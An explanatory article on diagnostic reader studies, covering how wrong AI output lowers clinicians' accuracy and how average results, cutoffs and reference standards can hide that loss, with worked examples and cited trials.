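# Measuring how wrong AI output changes clinicians' accuracy in diagnostic reader studies

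## What a diagnostic reader study measures

A diagnostic reader study is an experiment in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of cases whose true diagnosis the investigators already know. The clinicians are called readers, as in reading an X-ray. A case is one patient's material, such as a mammogram, a set of tissue slides, or a recording of a hoarse voice. Each reader answers the same question about each case, for instance whether to call the patient back for more tests, and the investigators check the answers against the known diagnoses. To find out what an AI system contributes, they compare answers given with and without its output.

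Petrick, Chen and colleagues, who wrote *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (2023), are scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Their definition of a reader study requires readers to give an objective interpretation, such as a rating of how likely a disease is, so a questionnaire about whether doctors like the software does not qualify. They also note that readers often see only the image, or the image plus the AI output, without the patient's history or other tests, and that the case set often contains a far higher proportion of cases with disease than a clinic would see. Investigators accept these departures from clinical practice because they want to measure the difference between reading with AI and reading without it, and other variation would obscure that difference. The accuracy figures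 themselves are a poor guide to how well the same doctors perform at work.

### The reference standard

"Truth" in a reader study means the reference standard, the independent evidence that establishes each case's diagnosis. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance for makers of radiology detection software, lists the usual sources: a biopsy or laboratory test, another device, a follow-up examination, or the judgement of clinicians who review the case. Clinicians who supply that judgement should not also serve as readers.

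In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy*, Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 32 ear, nose and throat clinicians guess the cause of a patient's hoarseness from voice recordings and basic patient information. The correct diagnosis came from an examination of the larynx, with tissue analysis to confirm precancerous and malignant lesions. When the evidence conflicted, three senior specialists who had not seen the AI output decided the diagnosis.

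A reader study judges both the reader and the AI against the same standard, so a weak standard makes both judgements unreliable. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) tested school students rather than clinicians on 50 knee X-rays. AI help raised their accuracy by 4.9 percentage points when their answers were scored against the labels of a public image collection. A panel of one radiologist and two residents then graded the same images and put 23 of them in the indeterminate range. On the other 27, the gain was 2.4 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

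### Sensitivity, specificity, accuracy and ROC area

Suppose a reader looks at ten mammograms, four with cancer and six without, and gives each a suspicion score from 0 to 100. The four cancers get 90, 70, 55 and 30. The six healthy cases get 60, 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5. The reader recalls every woman whose score is 50 or more.

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader calls diseased, here three of four. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader calls healthy, here five of six. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the reader gets right, here eight of ten. Now let the same reader, with the same scores, become more cautious and recall at 30:

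| Recall at a score of | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 3/4 = 75% | 5/6 = 83% | 8/10 = 80% | 0.875 |
| 30 or more | 4/4 = 100% | 4/6 = 67% | 8/10 = 80% | 0.875 |

Accuracy has not moved, although the reader has swapped a missed cancer for a second false alarm.

The last column gives the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against 1 minus specificity at every possible threshold. The area measures how well the scores separate diseased from healthy cases, whatever threshold the reader uses. It can be calculated without plotting the curve, because it equals the share of all diseased-healthy pairs in which the diseased case has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. The example has 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. The scores of 90 and 70 are each higher than those of all six healthy cases, 55 is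 higher than five and 30 is higher than four, so the area is 21/24, or 0.875. Guessing would give about 0.5. For a study with several readers, *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis* (Gallas, 2022) averages the area over the readers.

The FDA guidance recommends an ROC measure for the primary analysis, along with sensitivity and specificity based on an actual decision (recall or no recall) rather than on the scores. A dental example shows why sensitivity and specificity should both be reported. According to the review *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Dental Caries Detection*, dentists who saw AI prompts on X-rays found more tooth decay than dentists without them, but also raised more false alarms. Their sensitivity was 0.758, against 0.443 without prompts, and their specificity was 0.854, against 0.963.

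Accuracy can mislead because it depends on how common the disease is in the case set. If four women in a thousand have cancer, a reader who never recalls anyone is 99.6% accurate. Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on prevalence mathematically, but they can shift with it in practice because readers respond to the mix of cases they see. In a mammography study that Gallas describes, readers recalled a larger share of both the women with cancer and the women without it when the set contained more cancers, while the ROC curves stayed almost the same. Interpreting accuracy also requires knowing the number of possible answers. Without AI, the clinicians in the hoarseness study were right 49.8% of the time, which would be about the same as guessing if they had two categories to choose from, but they had seven.

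Accuracy has a large practical advantage over ROC area in studies of AI errors. Each answer is right or wrong, so investigators can compute accuracy for any group of cases, including those the AI got wrong. ROC area requires both diseased and healthy cases, so investigators can't compute it for a group made up only of cancers the AI missed.

### Why many readers read the same many cases

Results from one reader or a handful of cases may not apply to clinicians and patients in general, so investigators sample both readers and cases. This is called the multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) design. In its "fully crossed" form, every reader reads every case twice, and only the diagnostic aid differs between the two readings. Readers see the cases in random order, and *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* notes that investigators often leave at least a month between two readings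 of a case so that memory does not help. Reader samples tend to be small. In *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, a systematic review, the median study had six readers.

The drawback of this design is that the answers are not independent. Ten readers who each read the same hundred cases give a thousand answers, but a skilled reader tends to be right across many cases, and readers tend to miss the same faint tumours. Gallas separates the variation into case difficulty, reader skill, and an interaction between them that comes from training and experience. For example, a reader may be good at a kind of case that most colleagues get wrong.

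Clustering by reader is easy to see in *From routine full-spine radiographs to decision-oriented Risser stratification*, where three surgeons each judged skeletal maturity on 50 X-rays without AI and reached 86%, 78% and 72% accuracy. Clustering by case is easier to overlook. Hou and colleagues collected 800 pairs of before-and-after answers on only 192 patients, each assessed by one to eleven readers. Treating the 800 pairs as independent would make the confidence intervals too narrow. Under the FDA guidance, intervals should therefore account for variation among both readers and cases.

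Clustering also means that extra readers don't fully substitute for extra cases. Gallas compares two layouts for 20 readers of mammograms. When all 20 read the same 30 cancers, the standard error of their average sensitivity is 0.056. When they are split into four groups that each read a different 20 of 80 cancers, it falls to 0.038, because the study covers more patients even though each reader sees fewer. Similarly, if the AI was wrong on five patients, a study with fifty readers will estimate the effect of those five errors precisely, but the effect of AI errors in general only roughly.

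### How the AI output reaches the reader

In computer-aided detection, or CAD, the output is a set of marks on the image. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, in *Computer Aided Detection*, describe the usual procedure for mammograms: the reader first interprets the images without the software, then switches it on, looks at the areas it has marked, and revises the first assessment if necessary. The marks are meant only to draw attention, and the reader decides what they mean. An image without marks is also an output. The tool they studied produced so many false marks that an unmarked image could seem more informative than a marked one, and some readers took the absence of marks as a reason not to recall the patient.

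Other systems give a verdict. The students in the knee experiment saw "positive" or "negative", a confidence score as a percentage, and a heatmap, a coloured overlay meant to show which parts of the image influenced the model's output. The percentage measured how far the output was from the model's decision threshold, but a user could easily mistake it for the chance that the model was right.

A third form of output is a named category with text. Hou and colleagues gave their readers a card with one of seven diagnostic categories, ratings of voice quality, a count of how many of the model's passes over the recordings favoured each category, and a short written rationale. Nobody had checked the rationale for clinical soundness. A language model can also write out its diagnosis in prose. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the AI took the place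 of the first reader of a mammogram, and a human second reader could see its opinion when deciding.

Studies also vary in when they show the AI output. A concurrent display lets the reader consult the output at any point from the start, while a second-reader display shows it only after the reader has finished an ordinary interpretation. The FDA guidance pairs concurrent displays with crossover designs and second-reader displays with sequential designs. Readers who have already committed to an answer can compare it with the AI's, whereas readers who see the output at once may never form a separate opinion. A second-reader display also leaves a record of what each reader thought about each case just before seeing the AI output.

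### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other available evidence contradicts it. Alberdi and colleagues use the term for the result of that tendency, when a person makes more errors on a task with the machine's help than without it. They distinguish two kinds of error, using terms from research on airline pilots. A reader makes an error of commission by recalling a healthy woman because the software marked a harmless shadow, and an error of omission by passing over a visible cancer because the software left it unmarked.

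In the early 2000s, researchers studied how wrong output from computer-aided detection (CAD) software changed clinicians' accuracy in reading mammograms. In a 2004 experiment, readers who saw the software's output found fewer cancers than a similar group who read the same mammograms without it.

A reader study can measure the extra errors, but identifying their cause is much harder. Alberdi and colleagues consider several possible causes. Readers may search the image less carefully because they expect the software to catch what they miss. They may search just as carefully, find something doubtful, and treat the absence of a mark as reassurance. Or they may lean towards "no recall" on a doubtful case before they have looked at any marks, because they know the marks are coming. In that last case, a reader who fails to recall a patient with cancer has not overridden a sound judgement in deference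 to the software.

People do not always trust a machine more than a colleague. In the double-reading study of breast screening, when the first opinion was wrong, the second reader had about twice the odds of reaching the correct final decision if that opinion came from the AI rather than from a human.

### AI right or wrong, reader right or wrong

Each reading falls into one of four groups before the reader sees the AI output. The counts below come from the 800 assessments in Hou and colleagues' study, and some were calculated by subtraction from the reported totals.

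| | Reader right without AI | Reader wrong without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 296: the AI confirms a correct answer | 240: the AI can correct the reader |
| **AI wrong** | 102: the AI can mislead the reader | 162: neither has the correct answer |

The AI can help mainly in the 240 readings at the top right, where it was right and the reader was wrong, and harm mainly in the 102 at the bottom left, where it was wrong and the reader was right. Both were wrong in 162 readings. On a yes-or-no question they would then have made the same mistake, but with seven categories to choose from, they gave different wrong answers in 87 of the 162. In those readings, a reader could switch from one wrong answer to another without changing the accuracy figure.

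The loss on AI-wrong cases is readers' accuracy without the AI output minus their accuracy with it, counting only cases where the output was wrong. In the hoarseness study, accuracy on these cases fell from 38.6% to 29.9%, or about nine fewer correct answers per hundred readings (95% confidence interval from about one to nearly nineteen). The corresponding gain on AI-right cases was 14.7 percentage points.

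The loss in accuracy from wrong AI output is different from the overall change in accuracy with AI, and from how often readers agree with a wrong output. *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* reports that ROC area rose from 68.9% to 90.0% with AI, and that readers agreed with the AI in 70% of the cases where it missed an abnormality. Some of those readers would have missed the abnormality without the AI, so not all of that 70% is loss caused by the AI. The loss includes only what readers would otherwise have got right, so it can't exceed their unaided accuracy on the same cases, which was 38.6% in the hoarseness study. Alberdi and colleagues found that the mammography software mostly failed on cancers that readers were also likely to miss without it. An AI that is wrong on the same cases as readers can cause little loss, but it also doesn't help them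 on those cases.

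## How a low AI error rate hides losses in the average

The main result of most reader studies is the change in clinicians' accuracy averaged over all cases. That average combines the gain on cases where the AI is right with the loss on cases where it is wrong, and the AI error rate determines how much each counts.

### The average as gain minus loss

Let e be the AI error rate, the share of readings in which the AI output is wrong. Suppose that without AI, readers are right in a share a of the AI-right readings and a share b of the AI-wrong readings. Their overall accuracy is (1 − e)a + eb. With AI, their accuracy rises by the gain G on AI-right cases and falls by the loss L on AI-wrong cases, so overall accuracy becomes (1 − e)(a + G) + e(b − L). Subtracting the first expression from the second gives:

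**average change in accuracy = (1 − e)G − eL**

The starting accuracies a and b cancel out. The formula holds exactly whenever the same readers read the same cases with and without AI, regardless of how the readers behave.

In an invented study, the AI is wrong in 5% of readings. Compared with reading alone, readers' accuracy is 5 percentage points higher when the AI is right and 30 points lower when it is wrong. Over 1,000 readings, they get 47.5 more right in the 950 where the AI is right and 15 fewer right in the other 50. The net gain is 32.5 correct answers, so average accuracy rises by 3.25 points despite the 30-point loss when the AI is wrong. An AI with the same error rate that raised accuracy by 3.4 points when right and did not lower it when wrong would produce about the same average.

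A loss of accuracy on the readings the AI gets wrong lowers the average more when the AI is wrong more often. In the hoarseness study, the AI was wrong in 264 of 800 readings (33%), and the 8.7-point loss on those readings lowered the average by 2.9 points. If the AI had been wrong in 2% of readings, the same loss would have lowered the average by less than 0.2 points.

### Sensitivity and ROC area have the same problem

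Overall sensitivity is also an average, taken over patients with the disease. Suppose the AI misses 10 of 100 cancers. Without AI, readers find 72 of the 90 cancers the AI detects and 5 of the 10 it misses. With AI, they find 81 of the 90 and 2 of the 10. Overall sensitivity rises from 77% to 83%, even though sensitivity for the cancers the AI misses falls from 50% to 20%.

ROC area averages over pairs of one diseased and one healthy case, and the 10 cancers the AI missed appear in only a tenth of the pairs. If AI help raises the share of correctly ordered pairs from 0.85 to 0.92 for the 90 detected cancers but lowers it from 0.70 to 0.50 for the 10 missed ones, the total area rises from 0.835 to 0.878. A study could report that improvement even though readers using the AI scored the missed cancers no higher, on the whole, than healthy cases.

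### The PulmoFoundation trial

PulmoFoundation is an AI model that classifies digitised slides of lung tissue. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, tested it with eight pathologists at Nanfang Hospital in Guangzhou. Each pathologist diagnosed the same 658 cases once with the model and once without it, at least four weeks apart. Half the pathologists used the model first.

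The pathologists answered four kinds of question: whether a tumour in a biopsy had started in the lung or spread there, whether tissue frozen and examined during surgery was malignant, which of two main types a lung cancer was, and which organ a tumour had come from. In the AI condition, they saw the model's predicted label without any measure of its confidence.

Across 5,264 matched pairs of readings, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%, and all eight pathologists improved. The displayed label was wrong for 15 cases, or 120 readings (2.3%). The counts below come from the trial's supplementary tables, and some were calculated by subtraction.

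| | Readings | Right without AI | Right with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 5,144 | 4,347 (84.5%) | 4,800 (93.3%) | +8.8 points |
| AI wrong | 120 | 34 (28.3%) | 26 (21.7%) | −6.7 points |
| All | 5,264 | 4,381 (83.2%) | 4,826 (91.7%) | +8.5 points |

In the formula, the gain adds 0.977 × 8.8 = 8.6 points and the loss subtracts 0.023 × 6.7 = 0.15 points. Even if the pathologists using the AI had been wrong in all 120 readings where the AI was wrong, average accuracy would still have risen by 8.0 points. The average therefore gives almost no information about their accuracy in those readings.

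The loss of 6.7 points is the net effect of 12 readings that went from right to wrong and 4 that went from wrong to right. Guo and colleagues count the 12 as harm from adopting a wrong label and report them as 0.2% of all readings. That percentage is a fair measure of how often such harm occurred in the trial, but not of how likely a pathologist was to abandon a right answer on seeing a wrong label, because nearly all of the 5,264 readings in the denominator came with a right label.

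That likelihood can be calculated from the 120 readings in which the AI was wrong. In 93 of them, the pathologist's final answer matched the AI's wrong label. Without the AI, the pathologist had been wrong in 81 of those 93 and right in the other 12. In another 22 readings, the pathologist was right both with and without the AI. So the pathologist was right without the AI in 34 readings, and wrong with it in 12 of those 34, or 35%. The main text doesn't report the 22. Without it, a reader could work out only that the share was at least 12 in 39, or 31%, because at most 27 other readings could have been right without the AI.

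Guo and colleagues also report that pathologists adopted the wrong label in 77.5% (93 of 120) of the readings where the AI was wrong. Like the 70% agreement in the fetal ultrasound study, this figure includes answers that would have been wrong without the AI.

Some of the 12 changes may not have been due to the label. People sometimes answer differently when they see a case again weeks later. In this trial, when the AI label was right, 20 of the 4,347 readings that began right still became wrong. That is under 0.5%, compared with 35% when the label was wrong. But the AI-wrong cases were also harder. Of those 15 cases, 13 were in the hardest third of the set, judged by how often the pathologists got them right without AI, and answers to hard cases are probably less stable.

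The 35% is also a rough estimate, since it comes from 34 readings of no more than 15 cases. Six of the eight pathologists co-wrote the paper, and several of them had helped collect its slides, so they may have trusted the model more than an outside pathologist would, or known its weaknesses better.

Agreement among the pathologists rose along with accuracy. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance where 1 is perfect, went from 0.55 to 0.76. Guo and colleagues count this as a benefit, which it is when the label is right. But readers who follow the same label will agree more whether it is right or wrong, so higher agreement can't show that AI-wrong cases are safe. A second opinion is also less useful if the second pathologist has seen the same label.

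### Why the AI may be wrong more often in use

The 2.3% error rate applies to the 658 trial cases. For several reasons, the rate will probably differ on the cases seen by a hospital that adopts the system.

Investigators can only score a case if they know the diagnosis, so the trial excluded cases without a definitive one. In a companion study of consecutive patients at the same hospital, the team kept 250 biopsy patients and excluded 136 who either had no definitive diagnosis from the available tissue or had dropped out of follow-up. Cases that remain unresolved after standard tests are probably harder for the AI too, but nobody can check. Selection can also make a test set harder than practice. The trial's frozen sections came from cases that pathologists had been unsure about during surgery, though the AI was still right on 98% of them.

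Data from a single hospital are another concern. The team trained the classifiers for all four trial tasks on Nanfang cases, and its tests at other hospitals show how much the error rate can change. On a related task, telling benign from malignant biopsies, the model was wrong on about 6% of test cases from Nanfang and about 13% from another hospital. For telling primary from metastatic tumours in surgically removed tissue, its ROC area was 0.989 at Nanfang, and 0.902 and 0.869 at two other hospitals. However, in 18 comparisons between Nanfang and outside data, the ROC area was lower on the outside data in 6 and higher in 12.

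Published tests in radiology show declines more consistently. *Intelligence Architectures and Machine Learning Applications in Contemporary Spine Care* cites a review in which 81% of published external validations found lower performance on new data, and about a quarter found a drop in ROC area of 0.10 or more. A systematic review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found losses of up to 24% in specificity, while sensitivity stayed above 85% in most external tests. If that pattern is typical, much of the increase in errors at a new site will be false alarms. *TRIAGE*, a framework for evaluating medical AI, attributes such differences to scanners, imaging protocols and documentation habits, and adds that performance can decline at a single site as equipment and disease prevalence change.

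Tuned settings can make a test look better too. Most models produce a score, and someone has to choose the cutoff above which it counts as positive. In the companion study, PulmoFoundation predicted from the main tumour whether a cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. Its ROC area was 0.849, compared with 0.975 in the earlier test at the same hospital, and it was wrong on 103 of 386 patients. Guo and colleagues link the drop mainly to aggressive-looking tumours that had not spread. The 103 errors came at the cutoff that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity in those same 386 patients, whereas a hospital has to fix its cutoff before it knows the answers. *MammoDiff*, a paper on a mammography model, includes a similar warning about its own result. The developers chose the model's settings on data from the one hospital that also supplied the test images, and they expect it to do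 worse elsewhere.

A higher error rate lowers the average improvement more when the loss is larger. In the invented study, raising e from 5% to 13% with G and L unchanged would cut the average improvement from 3.25 points to 0.45. With the PulmoFoundation trial's figures, the improvement would still be 6.8 points at an error rate of 13%.

But L might change. Without AI, pathologists got only 28% of the trial cases that the AI got wrong right, so wrong AI output could lower their accuracy on those cases by at most 28 points. An unfamiliar scanner or tissue stain could make the AI fail on cases that pathologists find easy, where their accuracy could fall much further. A test at the original hospital could then underestimate both the error rate and the loss.

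### Whether a rare loss matters

Guo and colleagues argue that overall harm remained low because the model was so often right, and the counts support this. There were 12 readings that went from right to wrong with a wrong AI label and 473 that went from wrong to right with a correct one, about 39 times as many. A hospital that rejected the system because of the 12 harmful changes would also give up the 473 helpful ones. A large drop in accuracy on cases the AI gets wrong is therefore not by itself a reason to reject an AI system.

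Whether the argument holds at a given hospital depends on the AI's error rate there, how much accuracy clinicians lose when the AI is wrong, and how serious the errors are. The hospital can estimate the error rate by running the AI on its own recent cases without showing anyone the output. Measuring the loss requires enough AI-wrong cases of the kind the hospital is likely to see. As an example of serious errors, four of the 12 harmful changes confused adenocarcinoma with squamous cell carcinoma, and two lung cancer drugs, pemetrexed and bevacizumab, are contraindicated in squamous tumours. With a weight for seriousness, an investigator can solve the formula for the error rate at which the benefit disappears.

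The harm to patients also depends on whether anyone catches the mistake afterwards. A reader study stops at the pathologist's answer, but in a hospital a second pathologist may review the case. Guo and colleagues propose skipping that second review when the AI confidently predicts malignancy, which in their data would have applied to 69% of biopsies and 83% of frozen sections. All of those biopsies were malignant, but two of the frozen sections were benign. If the first pathologist had accepted the AI's label in those two cases, there would have been no second review to catch the error.

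## Deciding whether an AI output was right or wrong

Gain and loss both depend on which AI outputs the investigators call right and which they call wrong. A label such as "malignant" is easy to classify because it either agrees with the reference standard or doesn't. Many systems instead give marks, a score or a list, which can be right under one rule and wrong under another. As long as the reference standard and the scoring of the readers stay the same, the choice of rule changes how the average effect of AI divides into gain and loss, but not the average effect itself. A poor rule can therefore hide a loss without changing the main result.

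### Right patient, wrong place

Investigators can judge an AI output by patient, by image, or by lesion (the abnormality itself). At the patient level, the AI is right if it flags a patient who has the disease or clears one who doesn't. At the image level, it has to be right about each image separately. At the lesion level, it also has to mark the abnormality in the correct place.

In *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2024) reviewed 120 interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds. A commercial AI system had given all 120 screening mammograms its highest risk score. Four radiologists compared the AI's marks with where the tumour later appeared. Each breast had two views, taken from different angles. The third row below comes from adding up the reported counts.

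| Rule | AI right |
|---|---|
| Patient: top risk score for a woman with cancer | 120 of 120 |
| Lesion: mark on the tumour in at least one view | 93 of 120 (78%) |
| Image: mark on the tumour, each view judged separately | 119 of 240 (50%) |
| Lesion: mark on the tumour in both views | 26 of 120 (22%) |

The rule matters much less for cancers that radiologists had found at screening. In 126 such cancers with the top score, the AI's marks were in the right place in at least one view for all 126 and in both views for 100. In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) tested two other models on 120 high-scoring cancers found at screening, and each model misplaced its marks on only one cancer.

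Suppose a woman has cancer in her right breast, and the AI marks a harmless spot in her left. One reader, who would have noticed the cancer without the AI, looks at the mark instead and recalls her because of it. Patient-level scoring counts both the AI and the reader as right, so it misses the harm. A second reader, who would also have noticed the cancer, dismisses the mark, stops looking and clears her. Patient-level scoring counts this as an error made with correct AI output, so it reduces the measured benefit of correct output and leaves the measured harm of wrong output unchanged. If readers see marks, investigators should therefore judge the AI by lesion and record where readers thought the abnormality was. They also need a rule for images with one mark on the tumour and another on harmless tissue. Putting these mixed outputs in a separate group is probably better than classing them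 as right or wrong.

A high score can also be right by luck. The reviewers judged the original mammogram negative for 56 of the 120 interval cancers, including 19 of the 27 with misplaced marks.

### Where the cutoff falls

In the earlier study from which Koch and colleagues drew their cases, radiologists had found 949 cancers at screening. The AI scored 69 of them below 10, its top score, including 26 in its low-risk range, below 8. It therefore missed 7% of the cancers if only the top score counts as a warning, or 3% if a medium score also counts.

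The choice of cutoff also affects which cases count as wrong, and that can matter more than how many do. In the invented study below, ten readers judge eight patients with and without an AI score from 0 to 100.

| Patient | AI score | Readers right without AI | Readers right with AI | AI at cutoff 50 | AI at cutoff 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 90 | 8 | 10 | right | right |
| Cancer | 70 | 7 | 9 | right | right |
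| Cancer | 40 | 6 | 3 | **wrong** | right |
| Cancer | 10 | 3 | 2 | **wrong** | **wrong** |
| Healthy | 35 | 7 | 8 | right | **wrong** |
| Healthy | 20 | 8 | 9 | right | right |
| Healthy | 15 | 8 | 10 | right | right |
| Healthy | 5 | 9 | 10 | right | right |

With AI, readers' correct answers rise from 56 to 61 of 80, or by 6.25 percentage points. These answers are the same whichever cutoff is used to judge the AI, and at either cutoff the AI is wrong on two of the eight patients. At a cutoff of 50, readers' accuracy on those two patients falls from 9 of 20 to 5 of 20, a loss of 20 points, while accuracy on the other six rises by 15 points. At a cutoff of 30, accuracy on the two patients the AI gets wrong stays at 10 of 20, and accuracy on the other six rises by 8.3 points.

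The cutoff should match what the readers saw. If the software displayed "suspicious" for scores of 50 and above, it showed readers a cancer with a score of 40 as cleared, and the AI was wrong about it. Investigators can easily use a different cutoff by mistake. One of the models that Martiniussen and colleagues tested displays marks for scores of 10% and above, but they defined a high score as one in the top 5% of all scores. That definition suited a review of image features, but it would sort cases badly in a reader study, because readers respond to the marks.

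If readers saw only a number, there is no obvious cutoff for calling the output right or wrong. Investigators can use the cutoff that the clinic would act on and also report the loss in accuracy at one or two others.

### AI error as a distance

A study can also measure how far the AI's probability was from the truth, without using a cutoff. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) did this with 140 radiologists and chest X-rays from 324 patients. The AI displayed a probability from 0 to 100 for each of 15 findings, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung, and the radiologists answered on the same scale. The investigators took the truth to be the average of the probabilities given by five experienced chest radiologists. If that average was 95 and the AI's figure was 60, the AI error was 35. They calculated each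 radiologist's error in the same way and defined the effect of AI as the reduction in that error with AI assistance.

Of the 140 radiologists, 107 read 60 cases each, half with AI and half without, and never saw a case twice. The other 33 read their 60 cases both with and without AI, in sessions at least two weeks apart.

On average, AI help reduced the radiologists' error by 0.05 points, which is indistinguishable from nothing. The supplementary tables that Yu and colleagues published divide this average by the size of the AI error:

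| AI error | Share of readings | Effect of AI help, in points (minus = radiologists did worse) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 81.9% | +0.7 |
| 20 to 40 | 11.1% | −1.5 |
| 40 to 60 | 5.0% | −3.6 |
| 60 to 80 | 1.9% | −6.6 |
| Over 80 | 0.2% | −16.8 |

Multiplying each effect by its share gives a benefit of about 0.56 points from the first row and a harm of about 0.50 points from the other four combined. Most of that harm comes from AI errors between 20 and 60, which are common, and very little comes from the largest errors, a difference that classifying outputs only as right or wrong would have hidden.

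The last row is weaker evidence than its 371 readings suggest. They cover only two of the 15 findings and, at an average of about 44 readings per patient, probably come from only about eight wrong predictions. The pattern also varied by finding. Smaller AI errors were associated with better results for eight findings and worse results for two, bacterial pneumonia and consolidation. The overall trend was unclear when ROC area was the measure.

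Measuring only how far the AI's probability was from the correct value also ignores whether it was too high or too low. When the AI's probability was 20 to 40 points too high, radiologists' error grew by 2.9 points, but when it was too low by the same amount, their error shrank by 2.7 points. Yu and colleagues also point out that the cases with large AI errors may have differed from the rest in other ways, since the errors occurred naturally rather than being introduced by the researchers.

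The method needs probabilities from both the AI and the readers, so it can't be used with AI systems that show only a label. Averaging expert opinions to get the true value is also a problem, because an average of 50 can mean that the five experts disagreed. An AI that also gives 50 then has an error of zero, even though the patient either has the condition or doesn't. A useful check is to repeat the analysis with the experts' average converted to yes or no at 50. Yu and colleagues did this, and the overall relation between AI error and harm remained.

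### Near misses and ranked lists

Some AI outputs are ordered categories, and an error of one category matters more at some points on the scale than at others. In the Norwegian screening programme that supplied Koch and colleagues' cases, two radiologists score each breast from 1 to 5, and the case goes to a meeting if either gives a score of 2 or more. An AI suggestion of 2 instead of 1 can therefore lead to a healthy woman being considered for recall, whereas with a 4 instead of a 5 the case goes to the meeting either way. The same problem arises with BI-RADS, the widely used scale for mammogram reports, but the best-known experiment with it, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, classed each suggested category only as correct or incorrect.

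Counting near misses as right can hide both the help and the harm from AI. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, physicians sorted deposits in neck arteries into numbered types. Junior physicians mistook type VI for the neighbouring type IV–V in 88 of 800 readings without AI, but in only 21 with one of the language models. In 33 readings they were right without AI and wrong with it, and at least 22 of those errors were also in a neighbouring type. Counting a neighbouring type as right would have hidden both the drop from 88 errors to 21 and at least 22 of the 33 new errors. Counting near misses as right for the AI but not for the readers is worse. If a reader then switched from the correct type to the AI's near miss, the study would record that the reader became wrong after seeing correct AI output. Requiring an exact match is the safer main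 rule, with a separate count of the errors that would change treatment.

Language models often give a ranked list of diagnoses. Suppose the correct diagnosis comes first in 60 of 100 cases, comes second or third in 25, and is missing from the list in 15. The AI error rate is 40% if only first place counts as correct and 15% if any of the top three places counts. In the 25 cases where it comes second or third, a doctor who hadn't thought of the correct diagnosis may recognise it on the list, while one who already had it may drop it for the diagnosis ranked first. Analysing those 25 cases separately shows which happens more often.

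Studies also need a rule for scoring readers' answers. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, radiologists could name three diagnoses for each examination. The correct diagnosis was among them in 75.4% of examinations without AI and 78.3% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures would not change if a radiologist moved the correct diagnosis from first place to third.

### When the reference standard follows the AI

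All these rules assume that the reference standard is independent of the AI. If the experts who set the standard saw the AI's output, they may have accepted some of its mistakes, which would then count as correct.

In a hypothetical study of 100 cases with a yes-or-no question, the AI is wrong on 10. On each of those 10, readers are right 60% of the time without AI and 30% with it, a loss of 30 points. On the other 90 they gain 5 points, so the average improvement is 1.5 points. If the expert panel saw the AI output and wrongly accepted it on 4 of the 10, readers' right answers on those four cases are scored as wrong and their wrong answers as right. Readers then seem to be right on those four 40% of the time without AI and 70% with it, a gain of 30 points. The AI error rate appears to be 6%, and the average improvement 3.9 points. Unlike a badly chosen cutoff, a reference standard contaminated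 in this way also inflates the main result, the average improvement.

Experts should decide the diagnosis and the location of any abnormality before they see any AI output. Koch and colleagues' reviewers could see the AI marks when they decided whether a mark matched the tumour, which may have made them more willing to accept a match. They could have outlined the tumour before seeing the marks. AI output is less likely to bias a biopsy result, but if the AI influenced who had a biopsy, the cancers it missed may be absent from the case set.

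The knee X-ray experiment by Baltay and colleagues illustrates how much results can change with the standard. The 51 school students read each image with and without AI, 28 days apart. Their gain with AI was smaller when judged by the panel's grades on the 27 images it could settle than by the public collection's labels on all 50. The AI had learned from labels in that same collection, but the panel never saw the AI output, so this is not a case of contamination. The table shows what happened to the AI's errors, with some figures calculated from the reported counts.

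| Reference standard | Images | AI wrong | Readings in which a student accepted a wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection labels | 50 | 15 | 15.6% |
| Collection labels, settled images only | 27 | 7 | 11.4% |
| Panel grades, settled images only | 27 | 6 | 7.8% |
| Panel grades, indeterminate counted as healthy | 50 | 15 | 13.9% |
| Panel grades, indeterminate counted as diseased | 50 | 20 | 20.9% |

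Only five image labels change between the second and third rows, all from healthy to diseased. The AI had called three of these images diseased and two healthy, so three of its errors became correct and two of its correct outputs became errors. The students had also recorded an answer just before seeing the AI output. On the 27 settled images, they changed 68 wrong answers to right and 33 right answers to wrong after seeing it, according to the collection's labels. Under the panel's labels, those counts were 61 and 40, so the five new labels raised the number of harmful changes by about a fifth.

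Neither standard is clearly correct. The three panel members agreed only slightly better than chance on the five-grade scale (kappa 0.18), and Baltay and colleagues claim only that the conclusions were unstable between the two standards. Their last two rows show that indeterminate cases are a particular problem, because the AI error count can be 15 or 20 depending on whether doubtful knees are classified as healthy or diseased, and someone who makes that decision after the fact can choose the count.

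Investigators should decide how to classify AI outputs as right or wrong before they analyse any readings. The study protocol should state the level of judgement, the cutoff, how close a mark or category has to be to count as right, how to score lists and what to do with indeterminate cases. Someone who has not seen the readers' answers can then use those rules to label every case AI-right or AI-wrong. If the investigators later prefer another rule, they can report its result next to the planned one, which stays the main result.

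## Building a case set that contains enough AI errors

Investigators need enough wrong outputs to measure a loss in clinicians' accuracy. They can include consecutive patients and accept however many errors the AI makes. They can search an archive for cases the AI got wrong and add them to the set. Or they can write wrong outputs themselves and present them as the AI's.

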